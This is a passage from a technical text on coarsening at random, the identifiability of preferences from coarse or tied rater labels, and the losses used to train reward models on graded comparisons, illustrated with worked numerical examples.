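Under CCAR, the only randomness is in the choice of partition. In *Coarsening at random*, Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) describe a procedure that seems more general. An experimenter asks whether the value lies in some set, uses the answer to choose the next question, and eventually stops. For example, an interviewer might ask whether a response deserves more than 50 and, if so, whether it deserves more than 75. The questions and the stopping point may depend on earlier answers and on chance, but on nothing else about the value. They wrote that they could not conceive of a more general mechanism that would occur in practice, and wondered whether this was "just a lack of imagination". Jaeger later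 proved that the procedure produces exactly the CCAR mechanisms.

Gill and colleagues also showed that other CAR mechanisms exist. In their standard example, put in terms of ratings, a rater knows which of three responses is best and tosses a fair coin to rule out one of the other two. If A is best, the rater says "A or B" half the time and "A or C" half the time. The probability of reporting a pair is the same whichever of its members is best, so CAR holds. But no random choice of partition could produce these reports, because a partition containing "A or B" must also contain "C" alone, and the rater never names a single response. Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR holds only if the coin is fair, given that all three pairs can be reported and any of the three responses can be best.

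A real rater would probably rule out whichever loser is more obviously bad. Suppose C is usually terrible, so raters who favour A or B rule out C 90% of the time. The few who favour C rule out A or B with equal probability. The label "A or C" then comes from 10% of the raters who favour A and 50% of those who favour C, so the face-value reading understates how often raters who give that label favour C.

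Jaeger gives two further procedures that satisfy CAR without always being CCAR:

- In the uniform noise model, the rater adds randomly drawn values to the true one. With three grades and two draws, each uniform over all three, a rater reports the true grade alone with probability 1/9, each pair containing it with probability 3/9, and all three grades with probability 2/9. These numbers are the same for every grade. People tend to hedge with neighbouring grades, however, and "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" alone can't satisfy the condition, because a rater at 2 has both labels available and a rater at 1 has only one.
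- In the propose-and-test model, the rater draws stock phrases at random until one fits. This can generate every CAR mechanism, but it generates CAR only if the phrases cover each grade with the same total probability. If the phrases are "poor to fair" and "fair to good", drawn equally often, they cover "fair" twice as often as "poor", and the condition fails.

Richard Gill and Peter Grünwald wanted a procedure that produces every CAR mechanism and needs no such balancing. In *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random*, they build it from uniform multicovers. A uniform multicover is a list of sets, possibly with repeats, in which every value appears exactly $k$ times. Given a value, the procedure picks one of the $k$ sets containing it, each with probability $1/k$. If a set $A$ appears $n_A$ times on the list, then

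$$q_A = \frac{n_A}{k},$$

which is the same for every value in $A$. When $k = 1$, the list is a partition. The three pairs are a multicover with $k = 2$. Gill and Grünwald prove that every CAR mechanism on a finite scale amounts to choosing a multicover at random, independently of the value, and then applying this procedure.

The number $k$, which they call the height, can be very large. Their construction for a five-grade scale uses the reports {2,3,4,5}, {1,2}, {1,4,5}, {1,3,4} and {1,3,5}, with probabilities 3/5, 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for anyone whose grade is in the set. The probabilities add up to 1 for every grade, and no other CAR mechanism uses exactly these five reports. It is hard to imagine a person rating this way. For odd numbers of grades, the height in this construction follows the Fibonacci sequence: 5 for five grades, 34 for nine, and about $5.7 \times 10^{20}$ for the 101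 whole numbers from 0 to 100.

### The dispute over robustness

Jaeger argues that we should expect only CCAR in practice, because other CAR mechanisms depend on exact numerical coincidences. He represents each procedure as a series of independent random draws, followed by a rule that turns the draws and the value into a report. A procedure is robust if it still satisfies CAR when the probabilities of the draws change, as long as every possible outcome remains possible. Choosing among partitions is robust because it satisfies CAR whatever the probabilities are, but ruling out a loser by coin flip is not robust.

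Jaeger proves that a mechanism can come from a robust CAR procedure exactly when it is CCAR. To see why, suppose two values in the same set lead to that report through different outcomes of the draws. CAR requires those outcomes to have equal probability, but a small change to the draws can make them unequal. So in a robust procedure, once the draws are settled, every value in a reported set must lead to that report, a property Jaeger calls honesty. Under an honest procedure, two different reports can't overlap for the same draws, because a value in the overlap would have to lead to both. The reports therefore form a partition, and the draws only determine which partition is used.

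Gill and Grünwald accept the theorem but reject this notion of robustness. Their procedure requires only uniform random choices, and they do not regard a uniform distribution as a finely tuned parameter. People make coins and dice without adjusting a device that could have had any bias. In their slides on the same work, *Algorithmic + Geometric characterization of CAR (Coarsening at Random)*, they write that "robustness is what you make of it" and concede that multicovers higher than 1 are dishonest in the technical sense, because the procedure uses information about the value that the report doesn't reveal.

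For human ratings, Jaeger's argument is stronger. A rater who hesitates between two labels has no equivalent of the coin a quiz-show host might toss, and the label that comes to mind first probably depends on the responses. The two sides disagree less about practice than about definitions. Gill and Grünwald think low multicovers might describe some natural processes, but they conclude that CAR mechanisms that are not CCAR will be very rare. A developer who wants to assume CAR should therefore be able to explain what divided the scale and why that division did not depend on the rater's judgement.

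*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) also says that CAR can hold only in quite restricted situations. In its example, a die roll is reported as "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". These reports overlap, so CAR can't hold for both.

### When labels can reveal a violation

If the procedure is unknown, the condition is hard to test on the labels alone, because the same labels can arise whether or not it holds. Jaeger gives the example of ten coin tosses, of which four are reported as heads, two as tails and four not at all. The face-value estimate of the probability of heads is 2/3, which is reasonable if the unreported coins rolled off the table. But the coins might be Irish euros, and one observer might report nothing when the harp comes up because they don't know whether it counts as heads. If it does, all four unreported tosses were heads and the estimate should be 8/10.

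Gill and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call "CAR is everything". If the scale is finite and the model places no restriction on how common each judgement is, then for any distribution of labels there is a population and a CAR mechanism that reproduce it exactly. Nielsen explains that maximising the face-value likelihood finds such a population. No number of labels can refute CAR in this setting, because the analyst's estimate can always be paired with a CAR mechanism that reproduces the observed labels exactly.

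The explanation may be absurd. For the rounded scores, it requires that nobody's true score is 50 and that 55% of the raters at each neighbouring score round to 50. Grünwald and Halpern therefore answer the slogan with "sometimes CAR is nothing", since the condition can force an analyst to give probability zero to judgements that people plausibly hold. An analyst who assumes that some raters do think 50 can reject CAR for these data, but that assumption comes from outside the labels.

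Restrictions on the possible reports can also make CAR testable. Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, studies data in which each person answers one yes-or-no question at a varying cut-point, such as whether a disease had begun by the time of a doctor's visit. The equivalent for ratings would be to ask each rater whether a response's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at or below a cut-off $c$. CAR then means that the cut-off is independent of the score. Let $a_1$ be the share of all raters who get a cut-off up to 1/2 and say the score is at or below it, and $a_2$ the share who get a cut-off of at least 1/2 and say the score is above it. Under independence,

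$$a_1 \le P(c \le \tfrac12)\,P(\text{score} \le \tfrac12), \qquad a_2 \le P(c \ge \tfrac12)\,P(\text{score} \ge \tfrac12).$$

A probability times its complement is at most 1/4, so under CAR $a_1 a_2$ is at most 1/16, or 0.0625, when scores and cut-offs are continuous. If both shares were 30%, their product would be 0.09, and CAR would be false. This could happen if the software tended to show low cut-offs for bad responses and high ones for good responses. The test cannot confirm CAR, because Cator points out that some mechanisms violate CAR and still produce data that satisfy every such inequality.

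The other way to make strong CAR refutable is to use a parametric model, which restricts how common the judgements can be. Jaeger gives an example with thirteen observations and a two-parameter model. The model has two independent yes-or-no properties, which we can call accuracy and politeness. Six of the thirteen reports are "accurate", three are "both or neither", three are "exactly one" and one is "polite but inaccurate". The fitted model gives every combination a positive probability, including "neither". A rater who thinks "neither" can only report "both or neither", so that label has probability 1. By CAR, raters who think "both" must also always give that label, so they never report "accurate", and then raters who think "accurate but impolite" can never report it either. But six raters did report "accurate". In an unrestricted model, setting the share of "neither" to zero would remove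 the contradiction, but in the two-parameter model this would also change the other shares.

With larger samples, an analyst can turn such contradictions into a statistical test. *On Testing the Missing at Random Assumption* (Jaeger, 2006) compares the best fit under missing at random with the best fit under no assumption about missingness. The method finds the unrestricted fit by alternating between filling in the incomplete records to best suit the current model and refitting the model to the completed records. In experiments on synthetic data, the ratio of the two fits' likelihoods was a good indicator of whether the condition held. A failed test doesn't show whether CAR or the distributional model is wrong, and Jaeger lists relaxing the model as one possible response.

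*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) provides a more recent test. It estimates averages for groups of people when only area-level totals are available. CAR there implies that an area's average outcome is linear in its group shares when the other covariates are held fixed, so an analyst can check whether a more flexible regression fits better. The paper still recommends a sensitivity analysis in every case, because a rejection doesn't measure how large the violation is or how much bias it causes.

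### Testing the condition with a Bradley-Terry model

Because Bradley-Terry is a parametric model, some violations should be detectable, and a short calculation shows which ones. Suppose each rater comparing responses $i$ and $j$ privately favours one of them, with Bradley-Terry probabilities given by the rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$. Some raters name their favourite, and the rest answer "undecided", which is consistent with favouring either response. Let $c_{ij}$ be the probability that a rater who favours $i$ over $j$ says so. CAR requires $c_{ij} = c_{ji}$.

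Like "no idea", "undecided" drops out of the face-value likelihood, so the model sees only the named winners. Their log-odds are

$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ named})}{P(j \text{ named})} = r_i - r_j + \log\frac{c_{ij}}{c_{ji}}.$$

If raters commit 90% of the time when one response wins and 60% of the time when the other does, the last term is $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.41 in favour of the response whose wins raters commit to more often. Whether anyone can detect this depends on what determines how readily raters commit.

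**Commitment that depends on position.** Suppose raters commit 90% of the time when the first-shown response wins and 60% when the second-shown one wins. Let responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and show them in the orders A–B, B–C and A–C. The true log-odds are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The observed log-odds are 0.91, 0.91 and 1.41. Bradley-Terry requires the first two to add up to the third, but they add up to 1.81. With enough raters on each pair, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that Bradley-Terry and CAR both hold.

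The analyst still can't conclude that CAR is the part that failed. Raters would name the same winners if they really favoured whichever response came first, by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, and if answering "undecided" were unrelated to which response they favoured within each displayed pair. The number of undecided answers could also be the same, since CAR allows that number to differ from pair to pair. Adding a position term to the model makes it fit perfectly again under either explanation.

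The two explanations imply the same rewards. If raters see each pair equally often in both orders, the position term absorbs the 0.41 and leaves the true differences. Under the commitment explanation, even an analyst who ignores the order gets the right rewards, because raters commit 90% of the time in one order and 60% in the other, averaging 75% whether they favour A or B.

**Commitment that depends on the winner.** Now suppose raters commit 90% of the time when a long answer wins and 60% when a short one wins, whatever the order or the opponent. They might feel that a long answer is easier to defend. The commitment probability then depends only on the winner, so $c_{ij} = c_i$, and the log-odds become

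$$(r_i + \log c_i) - (r_j + \log c_j).$$

This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward of every long answer has risen by 0.41 relative to that of every short one. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and nine reward differences determine all 45 log-odds. The model therefore places 36 independent constraints on the log-odds, and the biased data satisfy all of them.

If a long and a short answer were equally good, 45 of 100 raters would vote for the long one, 30 would vote for the short one and 25 would be undecided. The fitted model puts the long answer's chance of winning at 60%, and it ranks the long answer first whenever the short one is truly better by less than 0.41.

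The share of undecided labels is 10% when both answers are long and 40% when both are short. This difference hints at a violation of CAR, but it would also appear if raters found short answers harder to compare, regardless of which one they favoured. In that case, CAR would hold within each pair, and the extra 0.41 for long answers would be correct. The Bradley-Terry model fits equally well under both explanations, and more labels of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

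With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.1$ used earlier, an excess reward of 0.41 for the long answer multiplies the trained model's odds of giving it instead of an equally good short one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

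## Theory: what coarse labels determine about the underlying preferences

A rater who answers "anything from 0 to 100" to every question satisfies coarsening at random (CAR). The probability of that answer is 1 whatever the rater thinks, so an analyst can ignore the coarsening mechanism but learns nothing about the rater's preferences.

Labels can also be informative when the mechanism is not ignorable. In the earlier example, face-value estimates were wrong because 90% of raters who thought "equal" and 30% of those who thought "better" said only "equal or better". But an analyst who knew those two rates could divide the 20 exact reports of "equal" by 0.1 and the 350 of "better" by 0.7 to get the true counts, 200 and 500.

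CAR determines how an analyst should interpret a label. The labels identify the preferences if unlimited data would leave only one possible answer. Whether they do depends on which sets raters can report and what the analyst assumes about the judgements.

### How much information the labels keep

On a finite scale, the share of each label is a sum of the shares of the judgements, weighted by the coarsening probabilities. These weights form a matrix $T$, with a row for each label and a column for each judgement. If $p$ lists the shares of the judgements, $Tp$ lists the shares of the labels. Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, assume that the analyst knows $T$ and that $T$ has a left inverse, a matrix $R$ with $RT = I$. The analyst can then recover the shares of the judgements, because $p = R(Tp)$. If $T$ has no left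 inverse, different shares of judgements can produce the same shares of labels.

A developer can work out how common each preference is without an exact label for every judgement. Suppose the developer randomly gives each rater one of two forms. The first offers "worse" and "equal or better", and the second offers "worse or equal" and "better". Neither form offers "equal" as a separate answer. But if 30% choose "worse" on the first form and 50% choose "better" on the second, the remaining 20% must think "equal". With the first form alone, the developer couldn't tell how the other 70% split between "equal" and "better".

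Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, measure how much information survives. Their measure uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A coarsening mechanism is $\alpha$-information preserving if, for any two distributions of judgements $D_1$ and $D_2$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{labels from } D_1, \text{labels from } D_2) \ge \alpha \, \mathrm{TV}(D_1, D_2).$$

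Exact labels have $\alpha = 1$, and the rater who always says "anything from 0 to 100" has $\alpha = 0$. The two forms together have $\alpha = 1/2$.

Even very vague labels can have a positive $\alpha$. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, there are three options, and the label always includes the true one and adds each of the others with probability $p$. A short calculation gives $\alpha = 1 - p$. If $p = 0.9$, 81% of the labels list all three options and only 1% are exact. Two populations whose shares differ by 30 percentage points produce label distributions that differ by only 3 points, but this difference is detectable with a large enough sample.

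Fotakis and colleagues prove that coarse labels with a positive $\alpha$ can replace exact ones in any learning method that works through averages over the data. This includes training a neural network by gradient descent. To estimate one such average to within $\tau$ when there are $k$ exact values, their algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{k^4}{\tau^3 \alpha^2}$$

coarse labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the bound. The factor $k^4$ makes the guarantee far more useful for five grades than for 101 possible scores.

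The theorem assumes CCAR, with a partition independent of both the item and the judgement. It therefore doesn't cover the earlier example in which raters were vaguer about factual prompts than about creative ones, although likelihood methods can handle that case.

### Averages seen through a partition

A continuous scale has infinitely many possible judgements, so a few labels can't determine the share of each. Analysts usually assume a shape for the distribution and estimate its average. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where judgements of $d$ qualities are independent and normally distributed, with unknown means and a known variance of 1. The analyst sees only which cell of a partition each judgement falls in.

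With one quality, a single cut-off is enough to determine the mean, assuming a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Such a distribution has 84% of its probability above the point one unit below its mean, so if 84% of raters put a response above 3, the mean must be 4. Without the assumed shape, 84% above 3 would be compatible with almost any mean.

When raters judge two qualities, coarse labels can contain no information about one combination of them. Suppose raters judge accuracy and politeness but report only which bucket the sum falls in, with cut-offs at 0, 2 and 4. A response with mean accuracy 2 and mean politeness 0 falls in the four buckets 8%, 42%, 42% and 8% of the time. So does a response with means of 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. The labels identify the sum of the means but don't constrain their difference.

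The cells in this example are diagonal strips. If accuracy rises and politeness falls by the same amount, a point stays in its strip, however large the change. Kalavasis and colleagues call a set with this property a slab in that direction. They prove that if all the cells are convex, the labels fail to identify the mean if and only if almost every cell is a slab in the same direction. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and "almost every" means that any exceptions have zero total volume.

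It is easy to see that parallel slabs hide the mean, because shifting the mean along them leaves every cell's probability unchanged. To show that nothing else can hide it, Kalavasis and colleagues start with two different means that produce the same label shares:

- With convex cells, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the mean. Both means maximise the expected log-likelihood, so it must be flat on the line between them.
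- The curvature along that line equals the average variance left inside the cells minus 1, which is the variance before coarsening. Flatness means that the average variance left inside the cells is also 1.
- Confining a normal variable to a convex cell can't increase its variance. The remaining variance must therefore be exactly 1 in almost every cell.
- This is possible only if the cell places no restriction on the variable in that direction, which makes the cell a slab.

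A convex partition identifies either every possible mean or none. Rounding each quality to the nearest whole number makes the mean identifiable, because the cells are bounded boxes and no bounded set is a slab. In the accuracy and politeness example, both means become identifiable if raters also say which quality scored higher whenever the sum falls between 0 and 2, because this splits that strip into two cells that are not slabs. Accuracy scores higher in 92% of these answers when its mean is 2 above that of politeness, and in 8% when its mean is 2 below.

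Convexity matters because a label that joins separate regions can also make the mean impossible to recover. Suppose raters compare two responses and report only "about the same" or "clearly different", without naming the better one. "Clearly different" covers large gaps in both directions, so an average lead of 1 for A produces the same labels as an average lead of 1 for B. Fotakis and colleagues also prove that when cells are non-convex, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a mean that closely reproduces the observed labels.

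For convex cells and a positive $\alpha$, Kalavasis and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm. To get within $\varepsilon$ of a mean that lies at most $D$ from the origin, it needs on the order of

$$\frac{d D^2}{\alpha^4} + \frac{d}{\alpha^4 \varepsilon^2}$$

labels, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\alpha$ now raises the bound sixteenfold. The algorithm searches for the mean that makes the reported cells most likely. The simpler approach of replacing each cell with its midpoint and averaging can leave an error about as large as the cells themselves, however many labels there are.

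These bounds are worst-case guarantees, but even simple cases can require many coarse labels. With one quality and one cut-off, the standard formula for statistical information gives the number of coarse labels needed to match 100 exact scores. If the cut-off is at the mean, the number is 157. If it is three standard deviations away, almost everyone gives the same answer, and the number rises to about 6,900. In theory, a thumbs-down button that raters use only for terrible responses would identify the average quality of good ones, but it would take a very large number of labels.

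### What a choice between two answers determines

A plain "A is better" records only the sign of a noisy reward difference. If the noise is symmetric around zero and has the cumulative distribution $F$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = F(r_A - r_B).$$

The two possible labels never overlap, so CAR holds. The labels identify the probability that a rater prefers A, but turning this probability into a reward difference requires knowing $F$, which the Bradley-Terry model assumes is logistic.

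The table gives the reward difference that the same votes imply under three kinds of noise, scaled so that the differences match when 75% prefer A. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the other two, but it produces extreme values much more often.

| Share preferring A | Logistic noise | Normal noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
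| 90% | 2.20 | 2.09 | 3.38 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.79 | 34.96 |

The order of the responses is the same in every column. Logistic and normal noise give similar reward gaps until raters nearly all agree. At 99% agreement, the gaps differ by 0.81. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.1$ used earlier, that difference would change the trained model's odds of giving one answer over the other by a factor of about 3,000.

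Comparisons among three responses can test the choice of noise distribution. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, logistic noise implies that 90% prefer A to C, normal noise implies 91.1%, and Cauchy noise implies 85.2%. Ruling out Cauchy noise would be fairly easy, but separating logistic from normal noise by two standard errors would take about 2,800 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two percentages were known exactly.

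*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for tasks with many steps, where people compare sequences of actions. If their choices have logistic noise of known scale, unlimited comparisons between sequences of any length determine the reward of every possible step. If people always choose the sequence with the higher total reward, the comparisons are guaranteed to reveal only how the sequences rank. Noisy raters are therefore more informative than perfect ones, as long as the analyst knows the form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of differences.

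The size of a Bradley-Terry reward difference is hard to interpret. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, and 99% of raters prefer the clean one. Two other answers give opposite advice on a serious medical decision, and raters split 60 to 40. Bradley-Terry assigns a reward difference of 4.60 to the first pair and 0.41 to the second. These numbers correctly describe how predictable the votes are, but they measure how much each difference matters only if the noise is equally large in both comparisons, which seems unlikely.

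Choices between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes, can reveal the sizes of reward differences without relying on noise. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent choices of this kind determine total rewards up to an arbitrary zero point and unit. For example, a rater might choose between a guaranteed mediocre answer and a coin flip between an excellent answer and a terrible one. Changing the odds until the rater is indifferent shows where the mediocre answer's reward lies between the other two. Ordinary preference datasets contain comparisons of individual responses, not gambles.

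A developer choosing between language models is in effect choosing between gambles, because each model sometimes produces good responses and sometimes bad ones. A developer who knows only how the possible responses rank may not be able to tell which model is better on average.

### Comparing averages of grades

Suppose model A always gets grade 3 out of 5, while model B gets grades 2 and 5 equally often. If the grades are evenly spaced, B has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If grades 2, 3 and 5 are really worth 1, 4 and 5, A has the higher average, 4 to 3. Both sets of values respect the order of the grades, so we can't determine from the labels which is right. If raters instead compare one response from each model head-to-head, B wins half the time, so Bradley-Terry gives the two models equal rewards.

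One model has the higher average under every increasing set of values only if its responses are at least as likely as the other model's to get each grade or higher, and more likely for some grade. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, fails here because B gets grade 5 more often, while A gets grade 3 or higher more often. The developer can still say that B has more top grades and more low ones, since those claims don't depend on the spacing between the grades' values.

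How worrying this is depends on how uneven the spacing must be. If grades 2 and 5 keep their face values, A leads when grade 3 is worth more than 3.5, which makes the step from 2 to 3 larger than the steps from 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 combined. That would be quite plausible if grade 2 meant "contains a dangerous error".

Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that the problem remains even when the grades themselves satisfy stochastic dominance. They discuss surveys in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", but point out that the argument applies to any short ordered scale. Each grade covers a range of underlying values, and the labels don't show how values are spread within it.

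One of their examples works as follows if we replace happiness with the quality of responses:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Model D | 19% | 53% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The last two columns assume that quality is normally distributed, with thresholds at 0 and 1. Model D has fewer poor responses than Model C, more good ones and a higher estimated mean. But it has a larger spread, so the two fitted distributions cross at the 13th percentile. Below that point, D's responses are worse than C's.

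Since the scale is ordinal, an analyst may rescale it in any way that keeps the order. Replacing each quality $x$ with $-e^{-2x}$ makes each unit on the old scale 7.4 times as large as the next one up, which gives extra weight to very bad responses. C now has the higher mean, at −0.75 compared with −0.77 for D. The thresholds are transformed in the same way, so the predicted shares of "poor", "fair" and "good" don't change.

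Bond and Lang prove that if happiness in two groups follows the same standard two-parameter distribution, such as the normal or logistic, with different spreads, some increasing transformation always reverses the order of the group means. Equal spreads would prevent the reversal, but spreads estimated from large samples will almost never be exactly equal. The journal version, *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), examines nine prominent areas of happiness research. In all nine, the data reject the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a distribution, and plausible transformations reverse the standard results.

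Assuming a normal distribution can also produce absurd rankings by itself. In another of Bond and Lang's examples, 55% of each group choose the lowest of three grades. The other 45% choose the highest grade in the first group and the middle grade in the second. The first group looks happier, but the normal model ranks it lower. Since nobody in the first group chose the middle grade, the model can fit its answers only with an infinite variance. With more than half of those answers below the lower threshold, the group's estimated mean falls to minus infinity.

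Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that a reversal requires an effect that varies across the distribution, and they offer a simple test for this. If every response from model D were better than model C's corresponding response by the same amount, no increasing transformation could put C ahead.

The size of the required transformation also matters. Suppose D's standard deviation were 0.60 instead of 0.68, with C's at 0.59 and the means unchanged. The same kind of transformation would still reverse the ranking, but each unit would have to be worth about 20 million times as much as the next one up. A developer could reasonably dismiss that possibility, but the factor of 7.4 in the original example is much harder to dismiss, especially if the worst responses could cause serious harm.

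Bond and Lang consider anchoring the scale to an outcome that has natural units. For ratings, this could be the time a user needs to correct a response. But different outcomes could favour different models, and a developer who can measure the relevant outcome may not need the grades. Ordered-logit reward models estimate thresholds between graded preferences, but they don't avoid the problem because they fix the spacing by assuming logistic noise.

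### Sets of options and the assumption of one correct answer

When raters list several options, the labels can identify the correct one under a surprisingly weak condition. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, summarise a result from Liu and Dietterich (2014) for data in which each item has exactly one correct label and every reported set $S$ contains it. The result uses the ambiguity degree,

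$$\gamma = \sup P(\bar{y} \in S \mid x, y),$$

where the supremum is the largest value over all items $x$ with correct label $y$ and all wrong labels $\bar{y}$. It is the highest probability with which any wrong label accompanies the correct one. If $\gamma < 1$, a classifier can learn the correct labels by choosing answers that fall outside the reported sets as rarely as possible.

This is because every wrong answer has some chance of falling outside the reported set. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that chance is at least 10%, so a classifier whose answers fall outside the sets for only 0.5% of items can be wrong on at most 5% of items. This argument doesn't require CAR. Raters could include a wrong option 90% of the time when it is long and 20% of the time when it is short, and the correct option would still be the only one always included.

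Learning may still take an impractical amount of computation. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*, study items described by $d$ normally distributed features, where the correct label is whichever of $K$ linear functions of the features has the highest value. They construct a case in which each reported set leaves out one wrong option and every wrong option is sometimes left out, so $\gamma < 1$. They prove that any algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs either exponentially many averages or at least one that is extremely precise. Estimating an average that precisely would take a number of samples that grows like $d$ raised to a power proportional to $K$.

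In the construction, the options form a circle, and the probability of leaving out an option depends on its distance from the correct one. With eight options, the set leaves out the option directly opposite the correct one 25% of the time and each option three steps away 3.7% of the time. Because of this pattern, no average of a linear or quadratic function of the features gives any information about the labels. Knowing the pattern doesn't help, because it is the same for every problem in the construction.

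This result is consistent with the work of Fotakis and colleagues, whose algorithm requires a positive $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is zero because different mixtures of correct labels can produce identical reports. The correct labels are identifiable only because each item has exactly one.

The construction also violates CAR. If every set leaves out exactly one wrong option, CAR requires raters to leave out each wrong option equally often, which makes it easy to recover the share of raters who favour each option. With eight options, that share is 1 minus seven times the share who leave the option out. For example, if 10% of the sets leave out option A, 30% of raters favour it.

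The assumption that each item has one correct label is reasonable for photographs of animals, where a dog belongs to one breed even if an annotator hesitates between two, but it fits contested preferences badly. Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018) explain in *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models* that the ambiguity-degree results essentially require that no item could belong to two classes. If 55 of 100 raters prefer response B and 45 prefer A, the pair belongs to both the "A preferred" and "B preferred" classes.

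The method can then choose the minority's favourite. For example, if 45 of every 100 raters prefer A and all say so, while 60% of the 55 who prefer B answer "either", the reports are 45 for A, 22 for B and 33 for "either". Choosing A conflicts with 22 reports and choosing B conflicts with 45, so the method chooses A. The guarantee doesn't apply here, although the condition seems comfortably met because a wrong option accompanies a rater's favourite at most 60% of the time. The guarantee assumes that all raters have the same favourite, and training losses that try to pick out the one true option from each set rely on the same assumption.

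Dropping the assumption requires other information. Katz-Samuels and Scott allow the classes to overlap and give conditions under which the labels still identify the distribution of items in each class. One condition is that no two options appear in exactly the same sets, because the labels could not distinguish two options that did. Yoshida and colleagues' approach also allows overlap if the analyst knows the coarsening probabilities. In the example, an analyst who knew that 40% of B's supporters say so could divide the 22 reports by 0.4 to get the correct 55.

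Both approaches assume that each rater has one favourite. Suppose 30 of 100 raters answer "A", 10 answer "B" and 60 answer "either". If the 60 have hidden favourites and CAR holds, 75% of all raters prefer A. If the 60 mean that both responses are equally acceptable, "either" is their exact judgement. A is then acceptable to 90 raters and B to 70, and only 30% prefer A.

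## Training experiments with graded and tied preference labels

Methods for training reward models on graded and tied comparisons differ mainly in how they turn a label such as "slightly better" into a number. Researchers initially set the number by hand. Later methods learn it from the data or assume that the labels are correct on average.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

$\Delta$ denotes the reward of the response the rater preferred minus the reward of the other response. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for every grade of preference. In 2023 and 2024, developers modified this loss in three ways.

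| Loss | Formula | Settings, from the strongest grade to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Meta tried margins for Llama 2, Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, and Apple used soft labels. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these methods came with a model of how raters choose grades. Each formula still implies some assumptions about how raters make that choice.

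The margin loss uses $\sigma(\Delta - m)$, the probability that the reward difference plus logistic noise exceeds $m$. This makes it the face-value likelihood for a rater who reports only that the gap is larger than $m$. Raters who call a response "slightly better" presumably also mean that the gap isn't huge, which the loss ignores. The sets of gaps above each margin are also nested, which violates coarsening at random (CAR) because raters with large gaps have more labels available than raters with small ones. Margins also inflate the rewards. For example, if response A truly leads by 1, raters choose as Bradley-Terry predicts, and every label has a margin of 1, the fitted lead is 1.65.

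The scaled loss counts a "much better" as three votes. If 60 raters call A slightly better and 40 call B much better, B wins by 120 votes to 60, although most raters prefer A. A developer might want strong preferences to count for more, but the factor of three is a guess. In HelpSteer2-Preference, each pair has a single averaged label, so the weights mostly determine how heavily the loss penalizes errors on each pair.

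The **soft-label** loss treats a grade as a forecast of the share $p$ of people who would agree. It is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for "slightly better" and 2.94 for "significantly better". By choosing $p$ for each grade, the developer sets the size of every preference in advance.

Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often each reward model ranked the better response higher on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The scores were 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7 percent. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness grades raised them to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 percent. Using graded preferences helped a little, at least with the scaled loss.

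According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), raters for Llama 3 chose among four grades of preference, and Meta merged the top two and discarded the weaker two, "slightly better" and "marginally better".

### Dropping ties

Discarding ties distorts the size of preferences in a way that we can calculate, given a model of how ties arise. Suppose a rater's judgement is the true reward difference plus logistic noise, and the rater names a winner only if the judgement is above 1 or below −1. This is an ordered logit model with thresholds at 1 and −1. It is the same as the 1967 tie model with $\theta = e$, or about 2.72. If the analyst drops the ties, Bradley-Terry fits the log-odds of the remaining votes:

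$$\hat\Delta = \log\frac{\sigma(\Delta - 1)}{\sigma(-\Delta - 1)}.$$

| True difference | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B | Fitted, without the ties | Fitted, if coin flips settle the ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 18% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
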